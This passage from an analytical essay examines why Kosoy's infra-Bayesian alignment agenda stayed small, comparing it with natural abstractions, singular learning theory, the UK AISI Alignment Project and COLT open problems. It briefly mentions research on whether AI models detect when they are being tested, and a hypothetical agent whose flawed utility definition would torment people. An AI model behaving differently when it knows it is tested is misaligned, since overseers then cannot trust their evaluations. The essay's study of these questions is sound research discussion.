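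| 31 December 2023 | Her approach would fail mainly if someone else built unaligned AI first, and the theory still had a long way to go |
| February 2025 | Successful regulation would only buy time, and the agenda was the way to use it |
| Spring 2025 | No method was likely to reduce the risk much within two years, but it was more likely than not that more than 15 years remained |

"More than 15 years" may be a little shorter than "multiple decades", but both are too vague to compare properly. Kosoy doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate, so there is no sign that the rapid progress of late 2025 and 2026 changed her mind. She was still proving theorems about robust bandits in October 2026.

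In spring 2025 she argued that nothing would help much if only two years remained, so researchers may as well plan for a longer period. This argument leaves out the years in between. If the chance of having more than 15 years is only a little over half, there could be a substantial chance that dangerous AI arrives in, say, five to ten years. The theory would probably be unfinished by then, but some quicker project might help.

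When the theory arrives also depends on how many people work on it, so people who stay away because they expect it to be late delay it further. Two or three researchers would do 30 to 45 person-years of work in 15 years, and ten could do the same amount in three to five years if the problems can be divided among them. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that progress per hour of work had been pretty good and that most of the work still lay ahead.

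Other agent foundations researchers disagree about how much time is left. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argues that people working to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that only help if human-level AI arrives within ten years. Expecting more time, however, does not guarantee that anyone will choose Kosoy's framework over another. Abram, who advertised the job of explaining infra-Bayesianism in 2022, largely agrees with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Abram still included safer AI technology among the priorities that spring, which began the discussion of whether infra-Bayesianism could compete with language models. One researcher thought it would be very hard to make a safer technology competitive.

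At least one theorist clearly changed course. The person who had asked Kosoy about language models lost a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. The theorist wrote in a post from 2025 or 2026 that they now considered very short timelines more likely than not and were moving to research that would produce results sooner. They could follow the mathematics and agreed that the theory was necessary. Kosoy has few potential recruits like that, so even one such decision matters.

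The effect on funders is harder to trace. None of the agenda's known funders seems to have cited short timelines as a reason for ending support, and Coefficient Giving was probably a new funder in 2026.

Faster AI progress could also help the agenda, if AI systems do some of the work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is especially optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods. People can check proofs formally, and GPT-6 Astra has already improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's bounds. In the winter of 2024–25, a reviewer of Kosoy's 2023 statement suggested that solving her problems might be one of the main tasks for automated researchers. Another reviewer thought that future AI capabilities would suit the agenda surprisingly well, but still considered safety work based on AIXI overrated compared with agendas that rely on automation.

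If machines will soon prove the theorems, a mathematician deciding what to work on has less reason to spend a year learning to prove them by hand. People would still have to choose the definitions, but that is the part of the agenda a newcomer is least able to do without Kosoy.

### Fixing definitions too early

The MATS reviewer's strongest complaint was about one of those definitions. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs, and the mathematics doesn't let the agent assign a negative value to any computation, a restriction Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. Such an agent would create a hell and torment people for eons in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream has positive value and the torment has none.

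Kosoy replied that the universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room that the agent could use for something better. The reviewer still worried that the agent might force everyone on Earth into labour camps if that let it reach and fill more of the universe. The reviewer concluded that the principle was built too deeply into the framework to remove, and called physicalism a failed framework. Since Physicalist Superimitation relies on it, the reviewer didn't study that protocol closely.

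Kosoy took the objection seriously. By the end of 2024 she had sketched a possible solution, and she described monotonicity as by far the biggest issue with the framework. The early definition was open to change, but it had been in place for about three years and had helped to put off a trained mathematician.

Kosoy had a similar disagreement with a theorist who prefers logical induction, a MIRI theory that treats beliefs as market prices. Prices can move when traders think harder, even without news, and the theorist argued that people's values change in the same way, for instance after a night's sleep. The two also discussed an agent that only wants someone to press a button at some point in an endless future. However long the agent has waited, it can always wait another day. Kosoy was sceptical of goals that refer to an unlimited future, and the theorist asked if she was confident enough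 to rule them out as human values.

Kosoy answered that she trusts a general theory of rationality more than any detailed claim about what humans value. If the theory restricts which goals an agent can have, she would try to describe human values within those limits, while checking whether someone could loosen them. The MATS reviewer disagreed, arguing that a theory must be wrong if it implies that people should stop minding torture. The reviewer seems clearly right about torture, because people are more certain that it is bad than they are of any of the theory's assumptions. Kosoy's position is more reasonable in the case of the button, since few people have firm views about goals that cannot fail within any finite time.

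More broadly, Kosoy defends formalising early by arguing that working out the mathematics usually brings more understanding than philosophical argument, at least while the mathematical understanding is still shallow. The monotonicity principle partly supports her argument, because precise definitions made the flaw easy to state, and it might have gone unnoticed for longer in a vague theory.

The reviewer also complained that infra-Bayesianism had produced many definitions and conjectures but very few theorems showing an advantage over AIXI. This complaint was fair in February 2023, but the regret bounds of 2024 to 2026 have weakened it. The reviewer also advised newcomers to choose a problem, try to build their own theory, and look at Kosoy's work only after getting stuck. Anyone who followed this advice would not contribute to the agenda for some time, even if they cared about the same questions.

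### Doubt or difficulty?

People who gave up on the mathematics often couldn't judge whether the work was relevant, so their cases can't settle how much doubts about relevance mattered. One reader asked a founder of the field for an opinion on infra-Bayesianism because very few people seemed able to evaluate Kosoy's claims. People who had the training and chose other work provide more useful evidence.

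The MATS reviewer is the best documented case. This person applied to work with Kosoy because hers was the alignment agenda closest to pure mathematics, and had met other mathematicians who took it up for the same reason. The reviewer later thought this was a poor way to choose a research topic, and planned to look into other approaches. Doubts about the use of the mathematics drove the reviewer away, but its difficulty also played some part. After three months the reviewer didn't understand infra-Bayesianism in detail, and found even the simplest calculations in physicalism a huge struggle. According to the reviewer, Kosoy had said that only three people fully understood the original sequence.

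Another reader argued in 2023 that infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem only because the answer was put in by hand. Kosoy replied that she was interested in agents that learn, and that a learning agent has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. The reader thanked her but decided against studying the theory in depth, because her clearer account of its motivation had shown how far apart their philosophical approaches were.

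These cases suggest that doubts about relevance and timing turned away some people who had the ability. But the cases are few, and people who learn enough of the mathematics to write a detailed criticism aren't typical of those who stayed away. It would help to know why most of Kosoy's other MATS scholars left, since they had all passed her selection and spent months on the problems.

Academic learning theorists could provide a cleaner test, because they can work on a problem out of interest, whatever they think about alignment. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David did this with questions that have several right answers. If theorists start to work on robust bandits now that the main papers have appeared in their own venues, while equally qualified alignment researchers don't, difficulty will be a poor explanation for the alignment researchers' absence. If neither group works on them, the result will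 be less informative, because theorists can also find a problem too hard or dull.

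## How did programmes with looser problems, or equally hard mathematics, fare?

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety roughly doubled, from about 300 to about 600, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). If Kosoy's agenda had grown at the same pace, its two long-term researchers would have become four. It had two or three, so it fell behind the field by only one or two people.

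Other theoretical programmes make a better comparison than the whole field. Most of the figures come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey that sorts the field's work by agenda. For many agendas, the reviewers estimate full-time equivalents, which count two half-time researchers as one. They estimate three for the learning-theoretic agenda and name Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szucs. This supports the higher of the two possible headcounts for 2025.

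These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Someone from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment programme, commented under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that a language model seemed to have made up the titles listed for its work. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to turn into a paper, which should favour an agenda built on theorems over one built on informal essays.

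### Embedded Agency

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, published *Embedded Agency*, a set of illustrated posts about agents that are part of the world they reason about. (Demski later advertised the job of explaining infra-Bayesianism.) They ask how such an agent should make decisions and model its surroundings, how it could build a successor it can trust, and how it could keep its own parts from working against it. These questions overlap with Kosoy's work on nonrealizability.

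They explain most of these problems in words, with small examples. In one, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by proving theorems about its own program. If it proves that taking the $5 gives it $5 and that taking the $10 gives it nothing, it takes the $5. The absurd claim about the $10 is then true, because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent didn't take the $10. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that some agents of this kind would find such a proof.

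The example is precise, and the agent's mistake is obvious. But a solution would have to explain what it means for an agent to suppose that it takes the $10 when it can prove that it won't. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, so the problem would count as exploratory by the standard applied to Kosoy's list.

Arb's reviewers list ten works from 2025 for agent foundations and name at least eight people, including Demski, though they give no headcount. For Kosoy's agenda, they list six works and three people. This is some evidence that looser problems attract more people. A plausible reason is that a philosopher or programmer can respond to the $5 and $10 example with an essay after an afternoon's reading, while responding to most of Kosoy's problems requires a proof.

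However, the agent foundations entry covers much more than *Embedded Agency*, and eight people who share a topic could each be developing a separate framework rather than building on one another's work. Kosoy's two or three researchers use the same definitions, and each of their papers on robust bandits builds on the previous one. If the aim is a single theory, comparing headcounts exaggerates the looser programme's advantage.

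### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, began with a hypothesis that can be stated without mathematics. He suggests that very different minds, including AI systems, will tend to form the same high-level concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", because of how the world is structured. If he is right, people might be able to find human concepts inside an AI and use them to specify what it should do.

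Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later gave part of this idea an exact form, which they call a natural latent. Take two sets of observations, *X* and *Y*. A concept is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Once someone knows the concept's value, *X* gives them no further information about *Y*.
2. Someone can work out the concept's value from *X* alone, and also from *Y* alone.

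Suppose *X* and *Y* are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same biased coin. If we know the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other. We can also estimate the bias from either batch alone, usually to within about three percentage points. So the bias meets the conditions approximately, as real concepts would.

The definition leads quickly to a theorem. Suppose two minds make the same predictions about *X* and *Y* but use different concepts, *A* and *B*, and both concepts meet the conditions exactly. Once the value of *A* is fixed, *X* and *Y* are independent. If *B* could still vary, *X* and *Y* would have to vary together, because each of them determines *B*. That contradicts their independence, so *A* determines *B*. By the same argument *B* determines *A*, so each mind can translate the other's concept into its own.

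This proof needs only conditional probability, which students learn in a first course. It doesn't show that the concepts in real minds satisfy its conditions, and most of the hypothesis depends on that.

The natural abstractions programme had a memorable claim, easier mathematics than infra-Bayesianism, and both informal and formal questions to choose from. Yet Arb's reviewers estimate that only one to ten full-time equivalents work on it. They list ten works from 2025 and name five people, including Wentworth and Lorell. The programme may be somewhat larger than Kosoy's, or the same size. This suggests that Kosoy wouldn't have gained dozens of colleagues just by stating her problems more loosely or using simpler tools.

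### Harder mathematics with experiments

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, uses mathematics at least as advanced as Kosoy's. It draws on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. The theory starts from the fact that a neural network can behave identically with many different settings of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

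If a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its error is *a*² + *b*², only one setting is perfect. The settings with error below ε form a disc of area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. If the error is just *a*², *b* makes no difference, and the settings with error below ε form a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the strip only 10 times narrower. In general, the volume of settings with error below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip.

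The algebraic geometry is needed when the perfect settings form a more awkward shape. An error of *a*²*b*² is zero when either weight is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. The usual approximations of calculus fail where the two lines of the cross meet. Watanabe handles such points, called singularities, with a deep theorem that shows how to replace them with simpler shapes.

The learning coefficient helps to determine which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. With *n* training examples, the learner scores each region of settings at about

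*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average loss in the region's best setting and a lower score is better. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 40. The learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen about 31,000 examples. After that, the other solution's greater accuracy outweighs its complexity, and the learner switches.

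Engineers don't train real networks by exact Bayesian updating, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them. But researchers can estimate a local version of λ while a network trains and check whether it changes when the network's behaviour does. In its list of problems in learning theory, UK AISI asks whether these estimates could predict when a model will gain a capability or become less honest.

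Timaeus, a non-profit founded in 2023, applies the theory to alignment. Arb's reviewers list it under learning dynamics and developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. They estimate that this entry covers 10 to 50 full-time equivalents, and they list 14 works from 2025. The entry also includes people outside Timaeus, but even the low estimate is more than three times the size of Kosoy's group. So difficult mathematics isn't enough to keep a programme as small as hers.

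Several differences could explain the faster growth. The most important is probably that newcomers can run experiments. Someone who knows how to train a network can measure its learning coefficient without being able to prove Watanabe's theorems. The only large group to work on infra-Bayesianism, the 14 participants in Rapoport's SPAR project, came together to write a program too. The experiments also address doubts about relevance, because they use the kind of system that AI companies build.

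Singular learning theory also had a stronger academic base. Watanabe's book was published long before Timaeus was founded, and one of the founders, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who supervised students working on the theory. Kosoy and Appel had to invent infra-Bayesianism and teach it at the same time. Supporters of singular learning theory started teaching early too, holding a summit with introductory lectures in June 2023, a few months before they announced Timaeus.

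Funding is harder to assess. Arb's reviewers name Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds as funders for the entry. Kosoy looked for money in some of the same places, and CORAL's request on Manifund to fund a third researcher raised nothing. Access to different funders therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Donors may have preferred work with experiments, or Timaeus may have been better at asking for money.

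The headcount may also include many people who don't work on the difficult mathematics. If most of Timaeus's recruits run experiments, the number of people proving new theorems in singular learning theory for alignment could be almost as small as the number proving theorems about infra-Bayesianism. Arb's estimates don't separate experimental work from theorem-proving. The case does show that a programme can use advanced mathematics without requiring every newcomer to master it.

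### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project was a much larger attempt to bring outsiders into alignment research. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funding totalled £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

ALTER's $50,000 prize for work on Kosoy's agenda had attracted one entry in a year. Applicants to the Alignment Project had six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. But they only had to submit an expression of interest, and the project would fund research they hadn't done yet, while the ALTER prize rewarded only finished work. The Alignment Project was also open to experimental work and to fields unrelated to learning theory, so the totals are weak evidence of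 how much any particular problem appealed to researchers.

A grant could also create jobs. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reported that one grant would pay five of its researchers, about twice as many people as CORAL had, to work full-time on AI safety for two years. They will study an experimental question, whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them. Other grants were smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics received $165,000 each for one year.

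My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists learning theory as one of at least eleven priorities, from cryptography to cognitive science. The funded projects included some learning theory, but UK AISI's announcement gives no count by field. An even split of the 60 grants across eleven areas would have given learning theory five or six, though there is no reason to expect an even split.

The call matters for another reason, which is that it offered several of Kosoy's own problems to a far wider audience. At least seven questions in the learning theory list cite her work or mention infra-Bayesianism. Applicants could propose to:

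- find a simplicity prior that makes planning feasible, perhaps using string machines or compositional polytope-MDPs;
- prove a regret bound for environments with traps when the true environment isn't among the hypotheses, using password games as a test;
- find out whether infra-Bayesian learners reach an equilibrium in games where they keep meeting new opponents;
- extend ambiguous online learning to deep networks;
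- learn a reward that depends on things the agent never observes.

Some of these are looser than the originals. The question about ambiguous online learning, for instance, is whether a measure of difficulty from Kosoy's theory can predict how well a network resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. Such a prediction would have an obvious use, but the theory has no specified method for applying the measure to a large network. The question about the simplicity prior leaves out richness, the one requirement that Kosoy listed without a definition.

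The question about unobserved rewards is better designed for a newcomer. The world has a hidden state *S*, and people care about some function *R*\*(*S*), but the agent sees only partial observations and occasional ratings. UK AISI first asks when these data are enough to identify *R*\*, then how much data is needed. If they aren't enough, the fallback is to find lower and upper limits on *R*\* tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. A researcher who fails to identify the reward can still produce something useful, and an impossibility proof would count as progress.

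The same list includes the singular learning theory questions, and Edmund Lau, who has researched the theory's local learning coefficient, may have influenced their inclusion. UK AISI published the list on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, where it appears on Lau's profile. A programme with more trained people is more likely to have some in positions where they can influence what others work on.

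It isn't clear whether anyone applied to work on Kosoy's questions. Arb's reviewers list UK AISI among the funders of the learning-theoretic agenda, so the institute may have supported her own group. Grants to outsiders would be better evidence about recruitment, but the projects the institute describes involve established researchers who bring their own methods. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which should make the results of training easier to predict.

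These researchers didn't have to adopt an unfamiliar framework to take part, whereas Kosoy mostly needs people who will set aside their own projects and learn hers. An open call can draw hundreds of academics into alignment even if none of them takes up a particular agenda.

There may not be another round of grants soon. The government announced the grants in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and expected to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute still planned other academic grants.

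### Open problems at COLT

Kosoy's papers now appear at COLT, the main conference on machine learning theory, which has a tradition of publishing open problems. Researchers submit a short note that defines a question, explains its importance and reviews the known results. Precise statements should be most effective here, because the readers already have the training to work on the problems.

In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal used such a note to ask how the difficulty of reinforcement learning depends on the length of an episode. They scaled the rewards so that the total for an episode was at most 1, whether it lasted 10 steps or 1,000. They conjectured that an agent would still need more episodes of practice on the longer task, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps.

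Two years later, Ruosong Wang, Simon Du, Lin Yang and Sham Kakade refuted the conjecture by proving that the number of episodes needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. The precise statement had led to a definite answer from people who hadn't posed the problem.

One of the solvers, though, Kakade, was a co-author of a textbook on reinforcement learning theory with Jiang and Agarwal, who had posed the problem. Even in a mature field with many qualified readers, an answer can come from someone close to the people who asked, so the close ties among Kosoy's co-authors don't prove that her problem statements failed. However, COLT authors have a much larger circle of colleagues than Kosoy and her co-authors do.

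A problem that Manfred Warmuth posed in 2003 shows the limits of precision. He offered $600 for an answer to a question about compressing training data. Suppose a learner has to find an interval on a line from points labelled "inside" or "outside". It can keep only the leftmost and rightmost "inside" points and still label every example correctly. Those two points match the VC dimension of intervals, which is also two. VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of hypotheses is. Warmuth asked whether, for every class, the training data can be compressed to a number of examples proportional to the class's VC dimension.

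The question attracted interest but was still open twenty years later. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2015 that a number of examples depending only on the VC dimension is always enough, but their bound grows exponentially with that dimension. Other researchers solved special cases. Warmuth's $600 was about a hundredth of ALTER's prize, so the money can hardly explain why his problem drew more work. Learning theorists already knew the definitions, could publish partial results, and would earn their colleagues' respect by solving the problem.

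Kosoy could use the same route for some of her problems. Direction 7.2, on whether planning with traps is NP-easy, would suit a short note because complexity theorists know all its terms. Direction 4.1, on predicting random patterns with Solomonoff induction, might suit one too. Most of her other problems would first need a narrower target. Someone at COLT could answer Direction 7.2 without joining the agenda, or perhaps even caring about alignment, and the theorem would be just as useful.

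### How much the comparison can show

The table collects the available figures, with cells left empty where there is no reliable count. "Works" includes blog posts as well as papers. The entries for *Embedded Agency* and singular learning theory use Arb's broader categories.

| Programme | Began | How it states problems | Full-time researchers, 2025 | Works, 2025 | Papers by outsiders | Paid positions |
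|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2018 | Mostly defined objects without a set theorem | 3 | 6 | 1 in 2026 | 2 or 3 in 2025 |
| *Embedded Agency* | 2018 | Informal questions with examples | | 10 | | |
| Natural abstractions | About 2020 | A plain hypothesis, later with definitions | 1–10 | 10 | | |
| Singular learning theory | 2023 (Timaeus) | Mathematical and experimental questions | 10–50 | 14 | | |
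| Alignment Project | 2025 | Questions of varying precision | | | | 60 grants in 2026, number of jobs unknown |
| COLT open problems | By 2003 | Short, precise notes | | | | |

The lack of figures for papers by outsiders is a serious gap. On the optimistic view, precise problem statements should draw more contributions from outsiders, which total headcounts don't measure. A programme could grow entirely by hiring, or stay small while academics elsewhere solved its problems.

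The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of precision. Timaeus had experiments, an academic base and early teaching, and it started as interest in AI was rising. COLT had decades to build its community. Founders' skill at explaining, raising money and managing people also matters, and each programme has only one set of founders. With five comparisons and at least as many possible causes, several explanations will fit equally well.

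Timaeus shows that advanced mathematics does not always keep a programme tiny, and natural abstractions shows that a looser, more accessible idea is not enough to make one large. Difficulty and precision may still have an effect, since Timaeus might have grown faster with easier mathematics and natural abstractions might have stayed smaller without its informal version.

Better evidence may already exist in the Alignment Project's records. Its learning theory list offered Kosoy's problems and questions from singular learning theory to the same readers, with the same deadline and funding. Some of the questions were much more precise than others. If UK AISI counted how many applicants chose each one, and how many of them already had ties to the programme behind it, it would be much easier to separate the effect of a problem's wording from the effects of funding and founders.
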